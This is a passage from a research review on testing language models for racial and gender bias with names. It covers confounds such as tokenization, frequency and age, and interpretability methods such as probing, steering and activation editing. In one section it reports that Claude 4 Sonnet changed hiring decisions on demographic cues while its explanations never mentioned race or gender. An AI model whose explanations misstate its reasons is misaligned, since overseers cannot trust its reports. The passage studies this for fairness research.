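Shwartz and colleagues then had the models continue "[NAME] is a" for the most common American first names and the first names of people often discussed in the media. They generated 50 endings of 150 tokens for each name. For every pair of names of the same gender, they removed the names from the endings and trained a classifier to tell which name the model had been given. They scored each name by its average F1, a measure of accuracy on which guessing gets about 0.5 and perfect sorting gets 1. With the largest GPT-2, the average name scored 0.55, so the classifier usually did little better than guessing. Bernie scored 0.97,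 Donald 0.92 and Hillary 0.87. Virginia and Irma were also easy to identify, presumably because one is a state and the other was a hurricane.

The endings for politicians' names were also often more negative. With the largest GPT-2, the average name had a negativity score of 0.33, while Donald scored 0.55 and Hillary 0.49. Fame does not explain every high score, since Alice had the highest, at 0.62.

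Most of these celebrities are white, so the experiment is not about race, but it matters for any test that compares racial groups using a handful of names. Jamal, one of the names on Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés, was on Shwartz and colleagues' list because of Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist murdered in 2018. Brett was on the list because of Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the US Supreme Court that year. If a model trained on that year's news wrote about violence after "Jamal" and law after "Brett", a researcher could easily mistake the effect of the news for a racial stereotype.

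How many names a test needs also depends on how much scores vary between names. Negativity scores for the largest GPT-2 had a standard deviation of 0.077. With that much variation, the averages of two groups of ten names drawn at random would differ by chance, and the difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.034 (0.077 × √(2/10)). With a hundred names per group, it would be about 0.011. Generating more text for the same ten names would not remove this chance difference, because it comes from which names were drawn.

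### Rare names

Most names are not associated with a celebrity, but they still vary widely in how often they appear in training text. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted 3,757 American first names in reconstructions of the text used to train four models. In the web text that approximates GPT-2's training data, the median number of appearances was 13,593 for white men's names, 12,138 for Black men's names, 2,142 for white women's names, 1,034 for Black women's names and 679 for Hispanic women's names.

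Wolfe and Caliskan took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing the name Taylor, put every other name in its place, and measured how much each name's vector in the hidden states changed from one sentence to the next. In all four models, the vectors of rare names changed less with the surrounding words, but ended up further from the starting vectors that the model looks up for their tokens. Wolfe and Caliskan interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the model ties a rare name to the few training texts that contain it. If they are right, a description of someone with a rare name may reflect those texts more than anything the model learned about a group in general.

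They also tested whether rare names are closer to unpleasant words. For non-white names in BERT, an early Google model, they found a correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness, so rarer names tended to have less pleasant associations. This is the study's most quoted result, but it depends on the word list and the model. With a shorter list of pleasant and unpleasant words, the correlation in BERT was −0.02. In GPT-2 it was close to zero with both lists. Gender stereotypes in BERT followed the opposite pattern, since the model linked a woman's name more closely to family instead of career when the name was more common. Rarity clearly changes how a model processes a name, but it doesn't consistently make the associations worse.

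Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu (2023), in *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models*, found that how common a name is has a small effect on models' answers. They put the 200 most common and 200 least common names from US birth records into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, where the name should not matter. Even after they trained three models on the task, name frequency changed how much the answers agreed across names by 1% to 2%. Switching between men's and women's names had no significant effect.

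### Separating token count from race

Rare names are also more likely to be split into several tokens. BERT represented 61.9% of the white men's names in Wolfe and Caliskan's data as single tokens, compared with 8.1% of the Black women's names. An apparent racial difference may therefore be a difference between whole and split names.

An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tested this by varying either the demographics of a name or its number of tokens while holding the other fixed. They sorted 686 names by race, gender and number of tokens, with up to 30 names in each group, and used the same kind of social questions as Jeoung and colleagues. For each question they generated many wrong answers, then measured how often a model chose the ones containing a given word when the question was about a given name. For example, when the question was about Nichelle, BERT chose 183 of 5,457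 wrong answers containing "violent", or 3.4%. This gave each name 736 such rates, one per word.

They then checked whether these lists could tell two groups of names apart. They averaged the lists of three names from each group and assigned every name to the nearer average. If BERT treated the groups alike, about half the assignments would be right, but for nearly every pair of groups, almost all were. BERT's lists perfectly separated single-token Black women's names from single-token white women's names, a difference that splitting names into tokens could not explain. They also separated Black women's one-token names from their three-token names, which race could not explain. Single-token names of Asian men and Asian women were one of the few pairs that could not be told apart. Results for GPT-2 and RoBERTa, another early model, were similar but weaker.

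This is good evidence that token count does not fully account for the racial difference, but weaker evidence that race does. The groups were matched only on gender and token count, so one-token names of Black and white women may still differ in age, class or frequency.

### NameTrace

The most detailed study of split names, Nayeem and Rafiei's *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026), introduced a method called NameTrace. The method starts from pairs like Emily and Emilee, which a person hears as the same name. A tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, may keep Emily whole but split Emilee into "Emi" and "lee".

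Of the 497,583 first names tested, mainly from Florida voter records, only 23,095 were a single token in the tokenizer of at least one of 12 models, and 4,052 were a single token in all 12. A comparison between groups used 7,469 fairly common names with a clear link to one race and one gender.

| Names associated with | Women's names: single token in at least one tokenizer | Women's names: in all 12 | Men's names: single token in at least one tokenizer | Men's names: in all 12 |
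|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 35.1% | 5.0% | 64.8% | 14.9% |
| Asian people and Pacific Islanders | 35.6% | 6.9% | 57.3% | 10.8% |
| Hispanic people | 16.7% | 2.5% | 37.5% | 3.6% |
| Black people | 12.1% | 1.4% | 25.2% | 2.9% |

A white man's name is more than five times as likely as a Black woman's name to be a single token in at least one tokenizer. Adjusting for the name's length and frequency narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The odds of being a single token were still 0.42 times as high for Black-associated names as for white-associated names, and 3.36 times as high for men's names as for women's. But the adjustment measures frequency by how many people have the name, not how often it appears in text. Wolfe and Caliskan's counts show that men's names appear in text far more often than women's, so part of the remaining gap probably reflects who gets written about.

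Next, Nayeem and Rafiei asked whether splitting a name changes how a model assesses the person. They built 200 pairs, each with one name that is a single token in all three of their main models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B) and one that takes two or three tokens in all three. Both names in a pair had the same associated race and gender, with 25 pairs for each of eight combinations. Within those groups they chose the pairs with the lowest mismatch score:

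mismatch = |difference in log count| + 0.25 × |difference in length| + 1.5 × |difference in race share| + 1.5 × |difference in gender share| + 0.25 if the first letters differ

The race share is the proportion of a name's bearers who belong to its main racial group, and the gender share is the same proportion for its main gender. The measurement was set up on half the pairs and tested on the other half.

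Each prompt gave a role, such as screening applicants for an internship, then a name and a short file of evidence, and ended "In one adjective, [NAME] seems". There were four tasks: awarding a fellowship, hiring, assessing a patient and approving a loan. Nayeem and Rafiei did not let the model finish the sentence. They took the hidden state at one intermediate layer, turned it into probabilities for a short list of adjectives, and calculated a score:

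S = Σ P(adjective) × w(adjective), summing over the adjectives on the list

The weight w is a published dictionary's rating of how positive or negative a word is, rescaled to run from −5 to 5. For fellowships, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. For patients, the signs are reversed so that a higher score means more medical concern. "Worried" has a weight of 4.06 and "healthy" −2.88.

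Suppose, as an invented example, that the list had only those three fellowship adjectives. For a single-token name, the model gives "excellent" 0.30, "promising" 0.50 and "lacking" 0.20, for a score of 1.34. For a name split into multiple tokens, it gives 0.27, 0.50 and 0.23, for a score of 1.10. Moving just three percentage points from "excellent" to "lacking" lowers the score by 0.24.

The table shows the average gap on the test pairs at the intermediate layer and at the model's output. A positive number means the single-token name scored higher.

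| Task | What a high score means | Gap at the intermediate layer | Gap at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | Promise | 0.131 | −0.027 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Hiring | Competence | 0.072 | −0.100 |
| Patient assessment | Medical concern | 0.059 | −0.213 |
| Loan | Trustworthiness | 0.051 | 0.081 |

At the intermediate layer, single-token names did better than other names on all four tasks and in all eight racial and gender groups. But the size of the gap varied widely between models. For fellowships, it was 0.366 in Qwen, 0.026 in Llama and 0.001 in Ministral. Qwen accounted for more than 90% of the average gap on every task, so the result mostly reflects one small model.

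The reversals at the output matter more for descriptions because the output probabilities determine which adjective a reader sees. At the output, split names were more strongly linked to competence than single-token names. When Nayeem and Rafiei extended the test to eight models, the hiring gap at the output favoured split names in seven of them. Later layers had changed the signal and often reversed it. A researcher who finds less favourable associations with split names at an intermediate layer therefore can't assume that the model's text will also describe them less favourably.

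Post-training also changed the gaps, although it did not change the tokenizer. The gap for medical concern was 1.539 in the pretrained version of Qwen3-4B and −0.056 in a post-trained version, though the two were measured at different layers. So the tokenizer alone does not determine how splitting a name into tokens affects the gap.

Two further results show that the gaps are systematic. Subtracting the average gap in the first 100 pairs removed between 73% and 97% of the difference in the other 100. Nayeem and Rafiei also shifted the hidden states of two names in opposite directions along a line from unfavourable to favourable adjectives, and this changed which of the two people the model chose. The second result shows that the model uses the quality they measured, but not that the number of tokens produces that quality.

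Nayeem and Rafiei compared single-token names with names split into several tokens, matched on how many people have each name. They acknowledge that they could not observe how often each name occurs in the training text. Common strings get their own tokens, so a single-token name is likely to have appeared in that text more often, and in more varied contexts, than its partner. Emilee may also suggest a different generation or social class from Emily. A more direct test would give a model the same name both whole and in pieces, although forcing an unusual split would create an input that is rare in training.

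Even so, token count could distort a comparison between races. Suppose that 60% of the white names and 10% of the Black names in a test are single tokens, and that single-token names score 0.072 higher, as they did for hiring at the intermediate layer. The white names would score 0.036 higher on average, even if race itself had no effect on the scores.

### Age, popularity and the sentence

Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, compared several signals in one experiment. They gave five small open-weight models 30 sentences with a blank, such as "_ just celebrated a 45th birthday", and asked which of two names fitted better. The names came from the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s and the 2010s. Half the pairs differed in decade and half in gender. Each model gave 60,000 answers.

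A regression then estimated how much each attribute changed the odds that a model would choose a name. The ranges below are odds ratios calculated from the coefficients in the paper's table, because the ranges in the paper's text mix two scales.

| Attribute | Names the models tended to favour | Odds ratio, from the lowest model to the highest |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women's names | 1.28 to 2.20 |
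| Age | Names popular in the 1980s | 0.93 to 1.90 |
| Popularity | More popular names | 1.03 to 1.79 |
| Race | Names more common among white people | 0.94 to 1.21 |

Race had the smallest effect, and in two of the five models that effect was slightly in the opposite direction. A researcher who compared names by race without matching them on age and popularity could easily report one of the larger effects as a racial one.

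The ranking is rough, however. Bhetwal and colleagues deliberately varied gender and decade, but race varied only incidentally among very popular names, few of which are likely to be distinctive of a minority. A test designed around race might find a bigger effect. The preference for older names is also partly reasonable, since many of the sentences were about birthdays, taxes and retirement savings, and someone turning 45 is more likely to have a name from the 1980s. The paper is also inconsistent about which models it tested, listing the smallest Llama and Gemma in its methods but larger ones in its results.

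The models' preferences depended heavily on the sentence. They were more likely to choose women's names for "_ recently got in a fight with a spouse" than for the average sentence, and they had stronger preferences for a sentence about a new director managing ten teams than for one about friends playing with toys. Testing any of these models on a single sentence would therefore have been misleading.

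The order of the options mattered more than anything about the names, with odds of between 2.5 and 22 to one in favor of whichever name came first. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a similar warning from Vohra and Ravikiran, who changed only the names on job, loan and medical applications. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing, and switching from rating applicants to ranking them mattered about as much as race or gender did.

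Bhetwal and colleagues found no sign that token count affected the choices, which seems to contradict An and Rudinger. The results probably differ because Bhetwal and colleagues used only very popular names, which tokenizers rarely split into many pieces.

### Names as proxies for identity

A more basic criticism is that researchers should not treat names as evidence of race or gender. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, point out that the meaning of a name depends on place and time. Andrea is a boy's name in Italy but a girl's name in Germany, where the name Kevin suggests a lower social class. Many Chinese names lose any link to gender when written in the Latin alphabet, and many transgender people choose a name that suits them better than the one they were given.

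The resulting errors are large and vary by race and ethnicity. Gautam and colleagues cite a study by Lockhart and colleagues that compared the predictions of name-based software with how nearly 20,000 academic authors identified themselves. The software misclassified Black, Filipino, Middle Eastern and North African authors between 55% and 75% of the time, and white, Chinese and Korean authors less than 10% of the time. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) cites another study, in which a standard method undercounted Black people by about 19% and overcounted white people by 16%.

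Most experiments in this field leave out ambiguous names, so the people who remain are not typical of their group. *Who Gets Counted?* describes a similar problem in language models, which often refuse to guess a person's race. A model that answers only for easy names will look very accurate, because every tool gets those names right.

These arguments are decisive against using names to count how many Black scientists or women a field has. They are much weaker against matched-name tests, because measuring what a name evokes involves no claim about anyone who has it. If a model links "Lakisha" with poverty, that is a fact about the model whether or not a particular Lakisha is Black. Gautam and colleagues largely accept this. They consider it acceptable to study what a model associates with a name, such as whether it connects Madeleine with kindness, and unacceptable to draw conclusions about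 real people from names alone. They consider it only "marginally acceptable" to invent people, assume that everyone with a certain name is a woman, and draw conclusions about gender bias, because this reinforces the idea that names reveal identity.

The reply supports a narrower claim than many papers make, because the results of a matched-name test, like those of Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, apply only to people whose names others read as Black.

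Testing for racial stereotypes with names also depends on the model treating the name as a racial cue, and often it may not. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) measured how often three models inferred that a user was Black from various hints. GPT-5.2 did so 99.3% of the time when the prompt stated it outright, but between 8.6% and 35.6% of the time when the only hint was a name. For Llama 3.1, the range with names was 4.7% to 11.2%. The choice of names matters a lot, since those in AgentFairBench, which combined a first name with a surname, came across as intended almost every time. A model could also respond to associations that come with a name without classifying the person by race. But if a model rarely makes the inference, a finding of no difference is weak evidence that it lacks stereotypes about Black people.

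### Choosing names

Each of the confounds above has a practical remedy, though some are easier than others.

| Difference between names | What it can do to a description | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Famous bearer | Brings in facts and opinions about a celebrity | Check whether the model completes the first name with a celebrity's surname, and drop such names |
| Frequency in text | Leaves the model with few texts to draw on | Match names on counts in the training text or an open approximation of it |
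| Number of tokens | Changes how the model processes the name | Count tokens separately for every model tested, then match names or report results by token count |
| Age | Shifts jobs, hobbies and health | Match names on the decade when they were popular |
| Class | Shifts education and work | Match names on parents' education, where birth records include it |
| Perceived group | Hides the cue that the test depends on | Ask both people and the model which group they connect with the name |

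Researchers also need many names per group and several differently worded prompts, and should shuffle the names whenever a prompt contains more than one. A statistical correction can sometimes replace matching, as Siddique and colleagues attempted with their adjustment for rare names, but only if the formula is right.

Strict matching leaves few names to test for some groups. Of the 879 Black women's names in Nayeem and Rafiei's comparison, only about 12 are single tokens in all 12 tokenizers, compared with about 214 of the 1,433 white men's names. An and Rudinger found only 12 single-token names for Black women that met their criteria for GPT-2, and eight for Hispanic women. A test restricted to such names would be well controlled, but it would leave out the names of most Black and Hispanic women who have distinctive names.

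Token count may not be a confounder at all. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the effect, but the number of tokens in a name does not make people associate it with Black women. Black women's names appear less often in the text that developers collect, so tokenizers split them more often, and the model then processes them differently. A factor in the middle of such a causal chain is a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect under study.

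Whether to adjust for token count therefore depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model has learned a stereotype, meaning a link between a racial group and a trait, token count is a rival explanation and researchers should hold it fixed. White people with unusual names, such as Emilee, may get the same treatment for reasons unrelated to race. If the claim is that people with names common among Black women receive worse descriptions, adjusting would hide whatever part of that disadvantage comes from splitting their names into more tokens. As An and Rudinger argue, tracing unequal treatment to the tokenizer would not resolve the concern about fairness, though it might suggest a technical fix. A study that reports the difference between groups with and without the adjustment lets readers judge both claims.

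## The case for examining internal representations directly

Even when a researcher matches names perfectly, a model's hidden states may link a name with a trait without changing the description the model writes. Some researchers therefore examine the hidden states directly. They argue that such a link still matters because it may affect the output under a different prompt.

Outsiders can do this only with open-weight models, and they need to know which position and which layer to read.

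### Where information about a person collects

Research on factual recall studies how a model completes a sentence such as "The largest city in the United States is". In 2022, Meng and colleagues intervened on hidden states and found that a model builds its representation of a subject at the last token of the subject's name. In 2023, Geva and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions to trace what happens next. In their account, early layers add many attributes of the subject to the hidden state at that token. Attention in later layers then carries the relevant one to the end of the text, where the model makes its prediction.

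Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, later used a model's own descriptions to show the first of these stages. They took the hidden state at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B, an open-weight chat model, and had the model describe each one. For the first three layers it described a country, evidently Wales. For the fourth and fifth it described a royal title, and for the sixth it described Diana herself, including her marriage to Prince Charles. The hidden state had gradually incorporated information from more of the earlier tokens.

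In a test with full names, the last token of the surname is therefore the natural place to read.

Diana is an easy case because so many people have written about her. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared such descriptions with Wikipedia and found a much poorer match for 200 obscure subjects than for 200 popular ones. The recall studies also did not test whether guessing an unfamiliar person's trait, such as shyness, involves the same steps across the layers as recalling a fact.

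### Probes and steering

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as gender, from hidden states. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, used a common form:

P(race = c) = softmax(Wᵀh + b), taking the entry for category c

Here h is the last layer's hidden state, averaged over all the tokens of a text. W has one column of weights per racial category, and b is a list of constants. Training adjusts W and b to make the correct category more probable. On a collection of toxic statements about minorities, probes for three models identified the group about 75% of the time.

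A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, measured presence and use separately. In one of their test items, a grandson struggles with a taxi app while his grandfather gives advice, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. They attached either the correct answer or the stereotyped one to such texts and trained probes to tell the two versions apart. In all three models tested, the probes did best in the middle layers, but the estimated influence of the hidden states on the answer peaked at the last layer. The gap between the two peaks was 36% to 53% of the model's depth. These tests covered gender identity and five other categories, but not race.

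*Steering* tests influence by changing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes too:

new h = h + α × v

The vector v is often the average difference between a model's hidden states for two sets of texts, such as texts with Black-associated and white-associated names. The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets the direction. Researchers can also remove the part of the hidden state that lies along v. Nayeem and Rafiei used a form of steering when they shifted two names along a line between adjectives.

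### Reading a hidden state through a description

Probes can find only the categories that a researcher chose in advance. The method that Ghandeharioun and colleagues used for Diana, called Patchscopes, produces free text instead. To describe a named person, it would work as follows:

1. Run the model on a first prompt that contains the name, and save the hidden state at the name's last token from one layer.
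2. Run the model on a second prompt, which lists a few subjects with short descriptions and ends with a placeholder, "x".
3. At a chosen layer, replace the hidden state at "x" with the saved one, and let the model continue the text.

The second prompt does not contain the name, so anything specific to the person has to come from the saved vector and the calculation that follows. This is the most literal way to read a representation through a description, since the model writes an ordinary description of a person represented in the prompt only by one hidden state.

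Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared Patchscopes with probes on 12 tasks, such as identifying a company's chief executive or a country's currency from the hidden state at its name. Patchscopes was significantly more accurate on six tasks and worse on only one. It identified the right chief executive 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the probe. But the scoring favoured Patchscopes, which got credit if the answer appeared anywhere in 20 tokens of generated text after the hidden state was inserted at any layer, while the probe had a single guess. Some probes also had very little training data.

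The more serious difficulty is that the second run can add information that the saved vector did not hold. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the insertion may supply it. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Faithful-Patchscopes* with objects in unusual colours. They saved the hidden state at "broccoli" from a sentence about purple broccoli, inserted it into a question asking whether the object was green or purple, and found that models often answered "green". Across four models, the share of answers that matched the original sentence was on average 18.84% lower for objects strongly associated with one colour than for other objects.

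Gong and colleagues correct for this by running the second prompt again with the ordinary word "broccoli" in place of the inserted vector. They then combine the two sets of token scores, z:

corrected probabilities = softmax[(1 + α) × z(inserted) − α × z(ordinary)]

As an invented example, suppose α is 1. With the inserted vector, "green" scores 3 and "purple" scores 2. With the ordinary word, they score 4 and 0. The corrected scores are 2 for "green" (2 × 3 − 4) and 4 for "purple" (2 × 2 − 0), so the answer changes from "green" to "purple".

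This helps little with a bare name, which has no unusual context to recover. If the inserted vector and the ordinary name produce the same scores, the formula returns those scores unchanged, and the researcher still does not know whether the association was already in the saved vector or came from later layers.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) raise a related doubt in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* On six factual tasks from earlier work, they gave Llama 3.1 8B the original text and the question, with no inserted hidden state. It answered 64% correctly, compared with 38% for Patchscopes. They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the original text from hidden states, and answers based on its reconstructions matched Patchscopes on about half the tasks. In another test, the describing model had knowledge that the model under study lacked,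 and it used that knowledge to fill in answers.

In a Patchscopes description of Lakisha, the second run might therefore recover little more than the name from the saved hidden state, then describe Lakisha as it would in response to any prompt containing the name. Using the same second prompt for every name prevents its wording from causing differences between the descriptions, but the later layers can add associations with a particular name. The description would still be evidence of an association somewhere in the model, but only weak evidence that the association was in the saved hidden state.

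### Editing race and gender in hiring decisions

The strongest evidence for looking inside models comes from studies of decisions, where researchers can count outcomes. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés with names that suggested different races or genders and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. In a simple version of the task, the warnings kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero.

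The gaps returned when Karvonen and Marks made the task more realistic. They added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from the public careers pages of firms such as Meta, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points on average across the four warnings. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

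The models' written explanations did not reveal why their decisions changed. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic cue changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. A reader could find the effect by comparing the decisions, but not from the explanations alone.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the hidden states of four open-weight models. For race and for gender, they found a direction, u, from the average difference between two groups of texts in a separate, artificial dataset. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along that direction. At every layer and token, they moved the hidden state to the midpoint:

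new h = h − (h·u − b) × u

For example, if one group's average position were 4 and the other's 2, the midpoint would be 3. Tokens at 3.8 and 2.1 would both move to 3, and the rest of each token's vector would stay the same.

The edit usually cut the gaps to below one percentage point, and always to below 2.5. Mistral Small 24B, which had favoured Black candidates by 11 points with the Meta description, was among the models where the gap nearly disappeared. In settings without bias, the overall acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

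In a further test, Karvonen and Marks used résumés without names and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black institution, such as Howard University, or a mostly white one nearby, such as Georgetown. Models favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions, and the same edit greatly reduced this gap. Colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, but an edit based on a different dataset would be unlikely to work if the models were responding only to those differences. The test also partly addresses the worry that names signal too many things at once, since the race direction worked on a cue that was not a name.

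The experiment shows that information along these directions affected the decisions, but it does not show what the models associated with each group. A preference for Black candidates could come from a favourable stereotype or from an overcorrection against discrimination, and the edit would reduce the gap either way.

### Equal mortgage decisions with hidden differences

Karvonen and Marks removed a difference that had already appeared in the decisions, whereas Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, looked for differences inside a model whose decisions seemed fair. The two Bank of England researchers created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same income, credit score, loan and location, but one had a white-associated name and the other a Black-associated name, from lists of 15 each. The researchers had Gemma 3 12B, a post-trained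 model from Google, approve or deny each application.

The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its decision differed in only 22 pairs, favouring the white-associated name in 12 and the Black-associated name in 10. It was also equally confident about both groups.

Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the hidden states at the last token, where the model makes its decision. For each layer they calculated the average difference between the paired applications:

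μ = (1/N) × Σ (h for the Black-associated name − h for the white-associated name), summing over the N pairs

The length of this vector, μ, grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. They interpret this as the model amplifying a racial signal and suppressing it at the end. But the raw lengths exaggerate the growth. Hidden states can get longer from layer to layer as each layer adds to them, and μ was about 1% of the size of a typical hidden state both at layer 24 and near its peak at layer 46. Between those layers, μ seems to have grown roughly in proportion to the hidden states.

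To test whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann steered 100 pairs of applications along μ. The model had originally approved 32 of the applications with white-associated names. When they pushed these 32 towards the average for Black-associated names at layers 18 to 24, with α at 40, almost all the approvals became denials. Pushing in later layers had little effect. But when they took μ from layer 46 and added it at layer 24, all 32 decisions changed with α at only 10. They conclude that the large difference in later layers still carries information relevant to the decision. However, they do not report rescaling the vector, and μ is much longer at layer 46 than at layer 24, so the push may have been larger despite the smaller α.

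The effect was asymmetrical. When Tripathy and Buckmann steered denied applications with Black-associated names towards the white average, few became approvals. They see this as a directional bias that the equal approval rates concealed. Part of the asymmetry may simply reflect that denials were easier to produce. Gemma denied nearly three-quarters of all applications before steering, and steering denied applications with white-associated names also produced few approvals. In Qwen2.5 14B the asymmetry was reversed, with steering most effective on applications with Black-associated names, so it is hard to read the result as one racial stereotype that the models share.

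As a placebo test, they repeated the procedure with pairs in which both names belonged to the same racial group. The average difference vectors were much smaller and changed far fewer decisions, so merely swapping names is not enough to produce the effect. But a smaller vector is also a weaker intervention at the same α, and a random vector of the same length as the original μ would have been a stricter control. The placebo also can't separate race from other possible differences between the two lists of names, such as social class or number of tokens.

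Tripathy and Buckmann could not trace the difference to any specific racial feature. They used *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that break a hidden state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. At four layers, they looked for the features whose activity differed most between the two groups of applications, after accounting for credit score and the other financial details. None of the top features had an obvious connection to race. The information may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders may have been too small to isolate it.

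### Whether strong steering creates the effect

One objection to the mortgage result is that it relies on hidden states the model never produces in normal use. Changing the name on an application moves the hidden state by about μ on average, and that almost never changed a decision. The near-complete reversals required adding a vector 40 times as large, or about 40% of the size of a hidden state at layer 24. A vector that large could disrupt the calculation in ways unrelated to race.

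Strong interventions can disrupt a model's answers. When Tripathy and Buckmann steered Llama 3.1 8B, the combined probability of the two permitted answers fell below 0.5 at the layers that responded to steering, so the model was no longer doing the task properly. Hu and colleagues multiplied the activity of selected neurons by a negative factor. Qwen2.5 7B answered "unknown" 63% of the time when the factor's magnitude was 20, and never when it was 5.

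Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) offer the best reply in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They scaled their steering to the range of values a model produces for ordinary sentences, and stayed within that range. They also removed whatever the hidden state already contained along the chosen direction, so every input started from the same neutral point. They then measured how much the output changed per unit of steering.

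In one task, models classified 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. The words "female" and "male" hardly changed Llama 3.1 8B's predictions, but steering the model along a gender direction changed them much more. To test whether this reflected a real risk, Cyberey and colleagues replaced the explicit words with first names from US birth records and did no steering. The table shows the predicted chance of bad credit for women minus that for men, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean the model rated women as safer borrowers.

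| Model | Steering (change per unit) | Words "female" and "male" | Names at the extremes of the gender scale | All names more than 90% female or male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.11 | −0.69 | −4.26 | −1.26 |
| Ministral 8B | −2.36 | −1.16 | −2.94 | −1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.17 | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.03 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B | −3.66 | 1.10 | −1.84 | −0.44 |

With the most strongly gendered names, Llama 3.1 showed most of the gap that steering had suggested. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted to finance, steering correctly predicted the direction of the gap for names, while the explicit words produced a gap in the opposite direction. Ordinary inputs can therefore reveal an association that a simpler test misses. The match is weaker with the wider set of names, where the gap in Llama 3.1 shrinks to 1.26 points. The most strongly gendered names may also differ from the rest in age or ethnicity.

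This reply is weaker for race. In another task, models decided whether to convict a defendant based on a single remark. Steering towards a Black racial direction raised conviction rates in all four models, by 2 to 20 points per unit. But in all four, conviction rates were 6 to 15 points lower when the prompt said the speaker was Black than when it said the speaker was white. Post-training may have made the models cautious when a prompt mentions race openly. Alternatively, the direction may capture something other than race, since Cyberey and colleagues derived it from texts in African American and mainstream English, though a second direction derived from texts about racial identity also raised conviction rates. They did not run a test with names on this task that could distinguish between these explanations.

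Karvonen and Marks's edit largely avoids the objection because it moves hidden states to a point between the two groups without exaggerating their difference. If removing a difference of normal size makes a gap disappear, the model was probably using that difference. Strong steering supports only the weaker claim that a large enough push along the same direction can change a decision. The mortgage study therefore shows one way names could affect decisions, but not that Gemma's decisions depend on race without steering.

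### Separating stereotypes from knowledge of groups

Representations of race and gender have legitimate uses in a language model. For example, a model may need to recognise that a name is usually a woman's to translate a sentence into a language with gendered adjectives. Finding gender or race in the hidden states is therefore not evidence of a stereotype. If the same features support both recognition and stereotyping, removing the stereotype will also damage recognition.

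Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested this on Gemma 2 9B. The model had to assign a race or gender to 400 names, and then to 41 jobs, such as nurse and engineer. They used sparse autoencoders to find the features most involved in these choices, set them to zero, and measured the change in both tasks. Accuracy on names measured recognition. For jobs, they measured bias with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

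KL = Σ P(c) × log [P(c) / R(c)], summing over the categories c

P is the distribution of the model's choices and R is an even split, so a score of zero means the model assigned a job to each group equally often.

For gender, the best intervention reduced bias in jobs by only 6.1%, but it did so without harming recognition of names, which improved slightly. If a model had assigned a job to men 80% of the time, a 6.1% reduction would lower that to about 79%.

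For race, removing the features with the most influence on the model's answers about names reduced bias by 34.2% and lowered accuracy on names by 2.1%. Other ways of choosing features did far worse. One preserved accuracy but could increase racial bias by more than 95%, and another lowered accuracy by 14.5% with little benefit. Shan and Mueller describe stereotyping and recognition as independent mechanisms when summarizing their findings, but in their discussion they describe racial bias as deeply entangled with recognition. The results support independence much better for gender than for race.

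*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) found a similar contrast using invented patients. OLMo 7B wrote disproportionately about Black patients when asked for a case of sarcoidosis, and about Asian patients for hepatitis B. Replacing hidden states at a single layer changed the patient's gender more readily than their race. Replacing them across a window of five layers worked better for race, which suggests that racial information is more dispersed.

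Hu and colleagues found that race was spread over many individual neurons, the units inside a feed-forward network. Some neurons in the last four layers corresponded to group labels, while others corresponded to countries, languages or, in Llama 3.1 8B, Chinese surnames. Neurons linked to Native Americans often corresponded to words about colonisation. A name could activate only some of these neurons, but Hu and colleagues tested texts about groups, languages and countries, not first names.

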